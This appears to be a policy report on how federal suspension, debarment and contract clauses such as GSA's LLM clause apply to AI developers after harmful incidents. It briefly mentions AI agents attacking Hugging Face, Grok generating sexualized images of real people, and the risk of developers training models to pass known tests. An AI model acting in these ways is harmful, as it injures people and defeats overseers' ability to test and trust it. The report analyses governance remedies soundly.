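Some agencies use a model as part of a larger system. Anthropic said in July 2025 that Claude was already part of the defense software company Palantir's workflows on classified networks, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Google, OpenAI to Lead Development of AI Agents for Department of Defense*. OpenAI has a partnership with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A news report carried by LexisNexis says OpenAI changed its agreement with Microsoft so that rival cloud providers could help sell its models to national security customers.

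Whether the $45,000 limit covers these arrangements depends partly on what the supply agreement is for. Under Part 44, a subcontract provides supplies or services for performing a government contract or another subcontract. A cloud provider that offers a model to all its customers under a single agreement could argue that the agreement does not serve any particular government contract. Palantir would find it harder to argue this about a model on classified networks.

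Longer supply chains weaken the restriction further. Suppose an agency buys case-management software from a company that rents computing from a cloud provider, and the provider supplies the suspended company's model. The software company has no contract with the model maker, and the cloud provider is not excluded. If the agency bought the software on commercial terms, the software company does not have to pass the restriction down to the cloud provider, and the model can keep working as before. (*Subpart 9.4* appears to extend the duty of notice to every tier when an agency buys commercial services. But the clause that would carry the duty down exempts those purchases.)

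Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a contractor may not need to deal with the developer to use one. Excluding the developer would then block no transaction.

Agencies may also not know which models their software uses. In 2026, contractors had to search their own products for Claude.

### Other transaction agreements

At least two of the Pentagon's best-known AI deals were other transaction agreements. Anthropic describes its 2025 award as a two-year prototype agreement of this kind with a $200 million ceiling. The Defense Department's notice about OpenAI's award, reproduced by HigherGov, lists the same type of agreement and the same amount. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* also calls it an other transaction agreement.

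It is less clear whether the awards to Google and xAI were also other transaction agreements. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced "contract awards" to frontier AI companies (CDAO, 2025). Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies* lists the four recipients as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. The office also used the phrase "contract awards" for Anthropic's other transaction agreement, so the wording doesn't establish which form the Google and xAI awards took.

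The FAR does not cover these agreements, so section 9.405 cannot block them directly, but the separate rules on nonprocurement exclusion probably can. Under OMB's guidelines, a company excluded under the FAR is also ineligible for "covered transactions", which include all nonprocurement transactions except those on a list of exemptions.

Other transaction agreements are not on that list or among the FAR's examples of nonprocurement transactions, which include grants, loans and insurance. But the FAR gives only examples, and an agreement outside the procurement rules most naturally belongs in the nonprocurement category. The main doubt is that each agency puts OMB's guidance into effect through its own regulation, which it can use to exempt a type of transaction. The guidance itself also exempts transactions needed to respond to a recognized emergency.

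If the guidelines do apply, they are stricter than the FAR in one respect. A company that leads a project under an other transaction agreement would need an exception from the agency to award an excluded model maker a contract worth $25,000 or more, even for off-the-shelf items. A proposed debarment under the FAR also applies under the guidelines.

Agreements already in place may continue during a suspension, but the agency may not renew or extend them, apart from no-cost extensions of time, unless its head or a designee grants a written exception. According to HigherGov, an amendment to OpenAI's agreement moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar. If OpenAI had been suspended, the guidelines would have permitted the extra year at no cost, but the added dollar could have led to a dispute over whether the amendment needed an exception.

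HigherGov's record, last updated in March 2026, shows only about $2 million of the announced $200 million committed to OpenAI's agreement. A suspension might block the rest, but the guidelines are unclear on whether adding funds would count as continuing an agreement or extending it.

### Companies that also sell rockets, cloud services or a social network

An exclusion covers all of a company's divisions by default, but it covers affiliates only if the official names them and gives them notice and a chance to respond. Two businesses are affiliates if one controls or could control the other, or if a third party controls both. Signs of control include shared managers, owners, premises and employees.

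The effect of a suspension depends on how a company has arranged its businesses. Musk controls the rocket company SpaceX as well as xAI. An official who suspended only xAI would leave SpaceX free to compete for launch contracts. The official could suspend SpaceX too, but would have trouble explaining why a chatbot's failures made a rocket supplier untrustworthy. Agencies that rely on SpaceX launches would probably seek waivers at once.

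The social network X is more directly connected to the harm, because the sexualized images spread there. Excluding X would stop agencies from signing new advertising contracts with it. They could still post on the network, since an ordinary account involves no contract award.

The default is much harsher for a company that develops models and sells cloud services within one legal entity. If Google were organized that way, suspending it over a failure of its Gemini models would also bar its cloud business from new federal awards, unless the official limited the suspension.

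OpenAI presents the opposite risk because it holds its Pentagon agreement through a separate company, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. An official who named only the business that ran the Hugging Face tests could leave that company eligible. OpenAI would not necessarily escape an exclusion by creating a new company afterward. Shared managers, owners or principal employees would be signs that the new company was an affiliate, although the official would still have to name it.

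Officials also need to treat a company's affiliates consistently. The Congressional Research Service notes that the company could otherwise challenge an exclusion as unreasonable.

### Six purchases on the day of a suspension

Suppose an official suspends a model maker today, without naming any affiliates or limiting the suspension to particular products. Six agencies are using or want to buy the same model:

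| Purchase | What happens | Is a waiver needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A new contract with the model maker | Stops | Yes, from the agency head |
| A direct subscription with eight months left | Continues | Only to renew it or add new work |
| A new order under the model maker's own Federal Supply Schedule contract | Stops | Yes, from the agency head |
| A $200,000 subscription from a reseller, which must place a new order of about the same size with the model maker | Probably stops, unless the model counts as an off-the-shelf item | No agency waiver, but the reseller needs a compelling reason and must give notice |
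| Existing office software that uses the model through a cloud provider | Usually continues | No |
| A new prototype other transaction agreement with the model maker | Probably stops | Yes, a written exception from the agency head or a designee |

Suspending a vendor does not reliably stop the most dangerous purchases. It can block a new contract for an unrelated product, such as a transcription tool, while an existing subscription to the version that caused the harm continues.

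An exclusion applies to companies and contract awards, but a harm usually comes from one version of a model or one feature. The sexualized images came from Grok's image tools, not its document summarization. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that agencies could not buy.

An official can reduce the mismatch by limiting an exclusion to particular "commodities". Image generation would be a workable category, but a single model version would be too narrow. The company might replace that version within the 30 days it has to answer the notice, and the replacement might have the same fault.

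To remove a faulty model immediately, an agency would have to end the contract or order a suspension of use, for which GSA has drafted a clause. If the company is suspended, the risk of losing future sales may give it a reason to fix the model, but agencies with existing contracts can keep using the faulty version in the meantime.

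## Has exclusion been used after safety failures before, and did it change conduct?

The federal government has rarely excluded a large company after a deadly safety failure, and the evidence that exclusion changed anyone's conduct is weak. In the clearest case, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shut the oil company BP out of new federal business for about 16 months, then let it back in under a five-year agreement with outside monitoring.

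### BP after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosions on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the Gulf for almost three months.

EPA took more than two and a half years to suspend BP. In July 2012, BP made a presentation to the agency's suspending and debarring official on why it was presently responsible. On November 15, it agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal counts: 11 over the deaths, two under environmental laws and one for obstructing Congress. The official suspended BP 13 days later.

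In *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government* (2012), EPA cited BP's "lack of business integrity", as shown by its conduct over the blowout and reflected in the criminal charges. It added that suspension is standard practice when a criminal case raises a question about a contractor's responsibility. EPA had known about the deaths and the oil spill since 2010, but it suspended BP only in November 2012, after the company had agreed to plead guilty.

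The federal business at stake included oil and gas leases and fuel sales to the US military, which Loy (2012), in *U.S. suspends BP federal contracting*, calls a significant business for BP. BP kept its existing agreements but, according to PBS, could not lease more offshore tracts or renew its military fuel contracts.

The suspension extended beyond the subsidiary that had run the well. EPA suspended 25 BP entities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP* (2014). They included the parent company in London and businesses that sold aviation fuel and marine lubricants. After a court convicted the exploration subsidiary in January 2013, EPA also declared the subsidiary's Houston headquarters ineligible under the Clean Water Act.

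BP sued EPA in a federal court in Texas after the official upheld the suspensions in July 2013. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of allies filed a brief asking the court to find the agency's action unlawful. EPA responded in November by proposing to debar the company as well. The two sides settled on March 13, 2014, shortly before the government offered more than 40 million acres of the Gulf for lease. BP dropped the suit, so no judge ruled on whether EPA had acted lawfully.

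EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) runs to more than 40 pages. Its main monitoring terms are:

- BP hires and pays an independent auditor acceptable to EPA, who reviews the company's compliance every year. BP cannot claim legal privilege over the auditor's work.
- The exploration subsidiary must adopt and fund the recommendations of a process safety monitor, a post created by the criminal plea.
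- The subsidiary reports leaks, injuries, other notifiable incidents and overdue safety fixes to its own board, EPA and the offshore drilling regulator.
- EPA can inspect company records and interview US employees without a company representative in the room.
- BP tells EPA every quarter about new criminal investigations and certain lawsuits.

If BP materially breached the agreement, EPA could exclude the company for the breach as well as on the original grounds. BP could not charge the costs of the agreement to its federal contracts. EPA said it was not endorsing BP's safety or ethics programs, and it left contracting officers to make their own responsibility determination for each purchase.

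### Did the agreement make BP safer?

Many of the ethics terms required BP to "continue" or "maintain" things it already had, including its code of conduct, its staff hotline and its safety-linked bonuses for executives. The auditor and the duty to act on the safety monitor's findings probably mattered more. But the safety monitor came from the plea deal, which also put the exploration subsidiary on five years' probation, and regulators had meanwhile tightened the rules for offshore drilling. It would therefore be hard to say how much of any improvement in BP's safety record after 2014 was due to the exclusion.

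Two narrower exclusions, imposed over pollution and safety crimes, had already failed to stop another part of BP from committing worse crimes in the Gulf. In 2008, EPA declared BP's Prudhoe Bay facility in Alaska ineligible for federal contracts after a conviction over two oil spills. In 2009 it did the same to BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion had killed 15 workers in 2005. Both bans were in force when the Gulf well blew out, and EPA lifted them only in the 2014 agreement. Each covered a single site belonging to a different subsidiary from the one drilling in the Gulf, so the people drilling there may have felt little pressure from them.

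The agreement ran until March 2019. BP has not had another blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, but its later record is mixed. In September 2022, a fire at a refinery it operated near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. In 2023, its refining subsidiary, which had signed the 2014 agreement, accepted a $40 million penalty over alleged Clean Air Act violations at a refinery in Whiting, Indiana. A company with many refineries will have some accidents, and nobody can observe how BP would have behaved without the suspension.

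### Boeing and the environmental statutes

By contrast, the government imposed no lasting exclusion on Boeing after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the plane's flight-control software. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States but deferred the case, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Its admissions could have supported a proposed debarment.

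Boeing later came close to a conviction. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that the company had breached the 2021 deal by failing to run an adequate compliance program, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea agreement in December. Prosecutors then settled for a non-prosecution agreement, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. In March 2025, while the case was still open, the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter jet.

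Exclusion is automatic under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. If a company is convicted of certain offenses under either law, the facility where the offense occurred becomes ineligible for contracts with any federal agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ban lasts until the head of EPA certifies that the company has corrected the problem. Only the president can waive the ban, and must first find that a waiver is in the country's "paramount interest" and notify Congress.

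BP lost its eligibility and Boeing kept it, although the Boeing crashes killed far more people than the BP rig explosion. BP had agreed to plead guilty before EPA acted, whereas Boeing's plea never took effect. The government could also buy fuel elsewhere, but very few companies can build its fighters and tankers. It may also have mattered that the official who handled BP worked for an environmental regulator, while Boeing's largest federal customer, the Defense Department, would itself have borne the consequences of excluding the company.

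The facility bans give officials no discretion to weigh these considerations, but each ban covers only one site and applies only if prosecutors win a conviction under a particular statute. No comparable law covers AI models.

### Two attempts to widen the responsibility test

Two administrations have tried to make contracting officers look at a company's wider legal record before each award. Neither rule lasted.

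The Clinton administration published the first, usually called the contractor responsibility rule, in December 2000. It took effect on January 19, 2001, the day before President Clinton left office. It required contracting officers to consider whether a company had complied satisfactorily with the law, particularly tax, labor, environmental, antitrust and consumer protection laws. Under the rule, a court ruling that a chatbot maker had deceived the public would plainly have been relevant.

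Business groups sued, and the Bush administration suspended the rule within months and revoked it that December. The agencies that issue the FAR concluded that the rule gave contracting officers too little guidance to prevent arbitrary or abusive decisions, and that its benefits did not justify its costs. The first objection has some merit, because a contracting officer who buys software isn't trained to judge a pollution case. But the older test of "integrity and business ethics", which the agencies restored, gives even less guidance.

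President Obama's Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order of July 2014 was narrower and more detailed. Companies bidding for contracts worth more than $500,000 would have had to disclose violations of 14 federal labor laws, and equivalent state laws, from the previous three years. The disclosures would have included preliminary findings by enforcement agencies that the companies were still contesting. Special advisers in each agency would have helped contracting officers weigh the violations when judging whether a company was responsible enough to receive a contract.

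The implementing rule was due to take effect on October 25, 2016. The day before, a federal judge in Texas, Marcia Crone, blocked most of it with a preliminary injunction. She found the challengers likely to succeed on several grounds:

- Congress had already laid down in the labor statutes who decides whether a company has broken the law and what follows, including when debarment does. The president and the agencies had no authority to add another system of penalties through procurement.
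- Forcing companies to publicize accusations that no court or agency had finally resolved violated their right to free speech.
- Making them answer for those accusations in order to win contracts, without a hearing first, denied them due process.
- A separate limit on mandatory arbitration of some employee claims conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act.

This was one trial court's preliminary view, and no appeals court reviewed it. In March 2017 Congress disapproved the rule under the Congressional Review Act, and President Trump revoked the underlying order. The disapproval bars agencies from issuing a rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it.

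The ruling's logic would apply only partly to AI. Federal law covers harm from AI models much less extensively than it covers labor, so a procurement rule would be less likely to conflict with a system of penalties Congress had already designed. The objections about unproven accusations would apply in full to any rule that made companies report complaints or subpoenas, but would be weaker if companies had to report only final judgments.

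### How often do agencies exclude anyone?

Official figures come out late. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee (ISDC) sent Congress its report for fiscal year 2023 on the last day of 2024. Set beside the fiscal year 2019 figures in a summary by the law firm Bradley (2021), it shows a fall in every kind of exclusion:

| Action | Fiscal year 2019 | Fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | 722 | 423 |
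| Proposed debarments | 1,437 | 1,165 |
| Debarments | 1,199 | 1,009 |
| Total | 3,358 | 2,597 |

In these figures, the committee counts actions, so if an agency suspends a company, proposes to debar it and then debars it, the committee counts three. The figures also include individuals. The committee reports that courts had already convicted a significant portion of the people and companies involved in debarment actions.

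Agencies signed 47 administrative agreements like BP's in fiscal year 2023. That was fewer than the year before, but the report gives the drop as 37, 40 and 48 percent in different places. EPA, which handles many environmental crimes, signed five of the 47.

Robbins and Nguyen (2025), in *Suspension And Debarment*, provide a separate count for later years. They use the government's exclusions database to count each excluded party once, in a selected group of agencies that award many contracts. They found 258 exclusions in fiscal year 2025, against 415 the year before, according to the summary in Jenner & Block's *Suspension And Debarment*. That was 38 percent lower and the lowest figure in the study's ten years. Ward & Berry's *Avoiding Suspension and Debarment* classifies only 78 of the 258 as firms with the usual characteristics of a contractor. Another 135 were individuals, and 45 were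 entities that did not look like contractors.

The count omits the Department of Homeland Security, one of the most active agencies, where exclusions have risen slightly since fiscal year 2023. It also leaves out recent suspensions by the Small Business Administration. McAdams and colleagues report that the agency suspended nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota at the end of 2025 and, soon afterward, more than 1,000 firms from a program for disadvantaged businesses. Those suspensions came after fiscal year 2025 had ended, and the agency imposed them under separate rules for loans and for that program.

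Nobody has established why exclusions fell. Robbins and Nguyen, who used to decide these cases for federal agencies, mention staff cuts, better behavior by contractors, and agencies increasingly raising concerns informally before issuing a notice. The official figures support the last explanation only for some years. Warning letters rose by 56 percent between fiscal years 2020 and 2022, according to Law360's *How Gov't Use Of Suspension And Debarment Has Evolved*. In fiscal year 2023, however, letters and agreements both fell steeply while exclusions rose by 3 percent, the opposite of what we would expect if agencies were replacing exclusions with softer measures.

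The ISDC report does not break its figures down by company size. Robbins and Nguyen tried to do so using public information on revenue and staff. They generally treated a firm as small if it had fewer than 100 employees or annual revenue below $10 million. They found that agencies exclude small US firms far more often than large ones, as Robbins had found a year earlier in *Suspension And Debarment* (2024). This alone does not prove favoritism, because small firms greatly outnumber large ones. But since 78 firms were excluded in fiscal year 2025, the number of large companies among them must have been very low.

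### "Too big to debar"

Critics of this pattern say that some companies are too big to debar, an argument Stevenson and Wagoner made about foreign bribery cases in *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011). Agencies depend on a few large suppliers, so officials avoid excluding them even after serious crimes. The companies know this and can treat fines as a cost of doing business, while a small firm that commits a lesser offense may lose its livelihood.

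Some government statements fit this account. Law360 found that the ISDC's report for fiscal years 2021 and 2022 repeatedly cited competition and American jobs as reasons to prefer alternatives to exclusion. Both reasons will usually favor a company with more workers and fewer rivals. Yukins and Drabkin's figures on labor violations also fit the account, because they show how much of the Defense Department's spending an automatic exclusion could disrupt.

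Tillipman replied in *A House of Cards Falls* (2012) that the slogan rests on a misunderstanding of what exclusion is for. Because exclusion is not a punishment, officials have no reason to exclude a company that has fixed its problems. Large companies can generally afford to do this by hiring investigators, replacing managers and building a compliance department, but a ten-person firm whose owner committed the fraud cannot easily replace its owner. On this view, officials would exclude small firms more often even if they applied the rules evenly.

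Large companies have sometimes been excluded too, including BP and Boeing. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space units after employees obtained a competitor's confidential documents during a contest for rocket launches. The suspension lasted about 20 months. The rest of Boeing remained eligible, which suggests that officials can act against a supplier they depend on if they exclude only the business at fault.

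I find the reply persuasive for companies that have fixed the problem, but it does not explain Boeing's treatment in 2024, when the Justice Department found that the company had not made the changes it had promised three years earlier. If present responsibility were the only consideration, that finding should have prompted at least a formal notice. The government's dependence on Boeing seems a better explanation, and similar dependence could protect an AI company whose model an agency could not quickly replace.

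### Does the threat of exclusion deter misconduct?

Good evidence on this is scarce. One of the few quantitative studies, *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999), measured how defense contractors' share prices moved when the press reported fraud investigations, charges or suspensions involving them. Prices fell, but much less for companies on the Pentagon's list of its 100 largest contractors than for the rest. Investors evidently expected the government to go easier on its biggest suppliers.

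The study measured expected cost, which is only part of deterrence. It did not track whether the companies committed less fraud afterward. It covered only companies with traded shares, so it is weak evidence about a private AI developer. It also looked only at fraud against the government, which gives an agency the strongest reason to react. News of an investigation may also lower a share price for reasons unrelated to exclusion, such as the prospect of fines.

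To test deterrence directly, researchers would need to compare excluded companies with similar ones that officials had let off, and track later violations. That is hard to do fairly. Officials tend to exclude companies that have not reformed and sign agreements with those that have, so the two groups differ from the start. Outside auditors also make later violations easier to find, so monitoring could look harmful even when it works.

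Practitioners are more confident. Robbins and Nguyen write that companies often improve their ethics and compliance programs to avoid exclusion, and they call the threat one of many catalysts for the changes. They have seen many such cases from the inside. But they now work at law firms, and they describe new policies and training, which do not necessarily mean fewer violations.

Making exclusion automatic does not necessarily strengthen the threat. Several federal labor laws require debarment for violations such as underpaying workers, yet Yukins and Drabkin found remarkably few debarments under them. The Labor Department usually lets a company correct the problem instead, because a company that closes after losing its contracts cannot pay its workers the back wages it owes.

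## What do federal AI purchasing rules require when a model causes harm?

Federal AI purchasing rules allow, and sometimes require, an agency to stop using a model that causes harm. But they do not make the harm a ground for excluding the company that built the model. To exclude the company, an official would still need to use the general procedure in Part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

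OMB has sent agencies three memoranda on AI since April 2025, and the Secretary of War issued one for his department in January 2026. A GSA contract clause for large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, took effect on October 19, 2026.

### When must an agency stop using a system?

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the first two memoranda on April 3, 2025, replacing two from the Biden administration. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) sets rules for agencies' own use of AI, whether they buy it or build it. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, people's rights, their access to housing or credit, their health and safety, or critical infrastructure.

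OMB presumes that AI uses in 15 categories are high-impact. These categories include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets federal benefits. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. An agency that cannot see a model's code or data can test it by querying it and observing the outputs. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm, train the people who operate it and maintain suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also give people affected by a decision a timely human review, and let users and the public send feedback.

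Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". It must also have a plan to suspend a system that performs badly until it is fixed, and must stop using it altogether if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk.

The duty to stop using a model therefore depends largely on whether the agency followed the required practices. An agency that skipped its impact assessment would have to switch off the model even if it had harmed nobody. If an agency had followed every practice and the model still harmed someone, the agency would first have to look for a way to reduce the risk.

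Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the high-impact practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, temporary pilot programs are exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer approves them. The memorandum does not cover AI used as part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the high-impact practices.

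Much everyday chatbot use probably falls outside these practices as well. When employees use a model to summarize reports or draft emails, its output is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. An agency that used Grok only in this way could have adopted it without an impact assessment, and the sexualized images on X would not have triggered the duty to stop using it. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an agency's AI system could not use the memorandum to force the agency to stop using that system.

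### What must the contract allow?

The other April memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers purchasing. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them after that date. It excludes common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, but would probably cover word processing software that people use mainly for its AI.

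Agencies must test the systems that bidders offer, as far as practicable, and should check each proposal for AI risks they missed earlier. An official who had read about a serious incident at a bidder could raise it then as a risk of the product, without deciding whether the company is honest.

After awarding the contract, the agency must be able to evaluate the system regularly, perhaps every quarter. It has to use its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see, and the vendor must allow enough access and time. M-25-22 protects only internal disclosure, so the contract cannot stop the agency from sharing the results internally but might stop it from warning the public.

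OMB only advises agencies on the contract terms that deal most directly with a harmful update. It encourages them to require vendors to correct behavior that the contract defines as unacceptable, and to have them return to an earlier version if a new one falls short of performance standards. Agencies "should consider" asking for notice of new features. Where practicable, they should also decide in advance what would make them retire a system. What counts as a failure, and what the vendor must do about it, therefore depends heavily on the contract each agency negotiates.

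The Federation of American Scientists found that AI guidance added on top of the FAR can confuse agencies and vendors, particularly about when in a purchase they should assess risks and impacts.

### Political bias has its own remedy

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for LLMs that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless users prompt those judgments or can readily see them.

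OMB's instructions followed on December 11, 2025, in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must put the principles into every new solicitation or order for an LLM. They must also ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, its published summaries of the model's training, risks and test results, its guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They can ask for more, such as bias test results and details of safety filters. Agencies also had until March 11, 2026, to give their employees a process for reporting outputs that violate the principles.

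A vendor that breaches the principles gets a chance to correct the problem. If it refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default. To support termination, M-26-04 tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". That label applies only to that contract and does not by itself affect whether the vendor can compete for others.

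The principles cover only some of the harms AI models have caused. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 could plausibly violate both principles if it happened in a product an agency had bought. But a model can produce a sexualized picture of a real person, or break into another company's computers, without expressing any political view. A chatbot that encouraged a suicidal user might violate neither principle, unless it also answered a factual question falsely.

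Hickok (2026) criticized M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring too little scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo's text supports both criticisms. An agency can meet the minimum requirements with documents the developer wrote, and it should amend an existing contract only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending it. However, resellers often know little about how a developer trained a model, so agencies would struggle to get much more from them.

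M-26-04 does not bind agencies when they buy AI for national security systems, although OMB encourages them to follow it. It expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

### "Any lawful use" at the Department of War

With national security systems outside the OMB rules, the Department of War has more freedom to set its own terms. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, on the department's AI strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Under such a term, the department can use a model for any purpose that the law allows, even if the company's usage policy forbids it. (Anthropic's refusal to accept terms of this kind led to its dispute with the department.)

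The term determines who decides how the military may use a model. It gives the department no new remedy when the model fails, and it could complicate a repair. After an accident, a developer might want to disable a function or tighten a safeguard. If the function also had a lawful military use, the department could object to restrictions on what it had bought. The developer would reply that it was fixing a defect, and the outcome would depend on the contract's exact wording.

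Hegseth also wanted the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for independent testing, and a serious fault may not show up until many people have used a model for months.

### How GSA drafted its clause

GSA's clause matters more to civilian agencies because many of them buy software through contracts that GSA negotiates. According to Holland & Knight (2026), GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026 and another in March, then formally asked for comments in June.

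The March version applied whenever a contractor supplied AI under a GSA contract or used AI to perform one, as Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains. A consultant who used a chatbot to help write a report might have had to comply. The draft would also have let the government suspend use of a system or terminate the contract for cause if the system violated the Unbiased AI Principles, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026).

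One provision resembled the Pentagon's demand because it would have licensed the government to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared soon after the government's public break with Anthropic. GSA had planned to add the clause to its Federal Supply Schedule contracts in March or April but postponed this after contractors objected.

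GSA published its revised draft on June 17, describing it as a request for feedback before a deviation, a formal rule or both. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions: the license was narrower, contractors could protect trade secrets when handing over documentation, and the government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) also describes a narrower license and scope.

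As Jenner & Block point out, the draft still let the government assess models without warning and without revealing which benchmarks it would use. That makes sense for safety testing, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass. But a company that never learned what the test was could not easily challenge a bad result.

PilieroMazza describes another provision that would help an agency catch a bad update. When a developer replaced a model, the contractor would have to make reasonable efforts to offer access to the new version alongside the old one, for 30 days after a major change and 15 days after a minor one. The agency could then run the same tests on both versions before switching.

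### What did critics want changed?

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. In *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, Robles (2026) reported in July that contractors generally thought the June draft was better than the previous one but still needed work.

Much of the criticism concerned who would be responsible for a model. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned of a chilling effect on companies that sell to the government and argued that GSA had written the clause as if contractors owned the models they supply. The complaint is fair in the case of resellers and software firms, which may license a model from a developer that will not tell them how it works. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews made the related point that obligations should depend on who handles government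 data, not on who developed the model.

In August, Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to GSA's revised AI clause. The objections included the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the proposal. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked for requirements that varied with the risk and worried about the cost to small businesses.

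Alston & Bird list two further objections: the clause would override companies' normal commercial terms, and it ran against the wider FAR overhaul, which is supposed to cut regulation. The first objection is hard for GSA to accept if it wants the clause to work, because a vendor's standard terms of service might forbid the tests an agency needs after an incident.

Civil liberties groups shared some of industry's concerns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology wrote jointly to GSA and named the Unbiased AI Principles as one of their main concerns. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, focused on data. At a July listening session, she proposed a test for when information about the government's use of a model deserves protection, even if no single record is sensitive.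 GSA later adopted a definition that uses almost the same criteria.

### The version now in force

GSA added the clause to memorandum RGO-2026-01 on September 28. Koses (2026) first issued the memorandum in January, in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, as part of GSA's overhaul of its own acquisition rules. The clause is a class deviation for now, and GSA still plans a formal rule after another round of public comment. Robles (2026) noted in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the text included some of the changes industry had requested.

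| | June 2026 draft | Clause in force since October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | An LLM processes government data, with exceptions for AI embedded in common commercial products and for incidental functions | The government is buying an LLM or a product in which one is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
| Bias and accuracy | Unbiased AI Principles, with a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity; the model must acknowledge uncertainty |
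| Suspension of use | Until the contractor resolves the performance problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | Up to a cap that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the affected order |
| Which subcontractors must comply | Depends on their role | Those that handle government data |

The government can run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the clause as allowing the government to suspend use of the LLM "at any time". The June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems, but an agency no longer needs to show that the model has failed a test or harmed anyone.

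The clause's most useful power after an incident is that it lets an agency suspend use of a model immediately. An agency could suspend use of ChatGPT on the day it learned of the Hugging Face attack, while it checked whether its model had the same weakness. It would not need the evidence required to suspend OpenAI itself as a contractor. An agency that had paid for a year in advance might get little money back for the months it did not use the model, unless its contract provided for a refund.

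The clause also covers products that an ordinary suspension of the vendor would miss. If an agency's case-management software runs on another company's model, the agency can order its direct contractor to stop using that model in the product. GSA also made the clause override conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking a button, so a contractor could not use them to prevent a test or a suspension.

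#### What must the contractor report?

A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes the model's output more biased or less truthful, weakens its safety guardrails, or worsens its performance. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a separate duty to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause.

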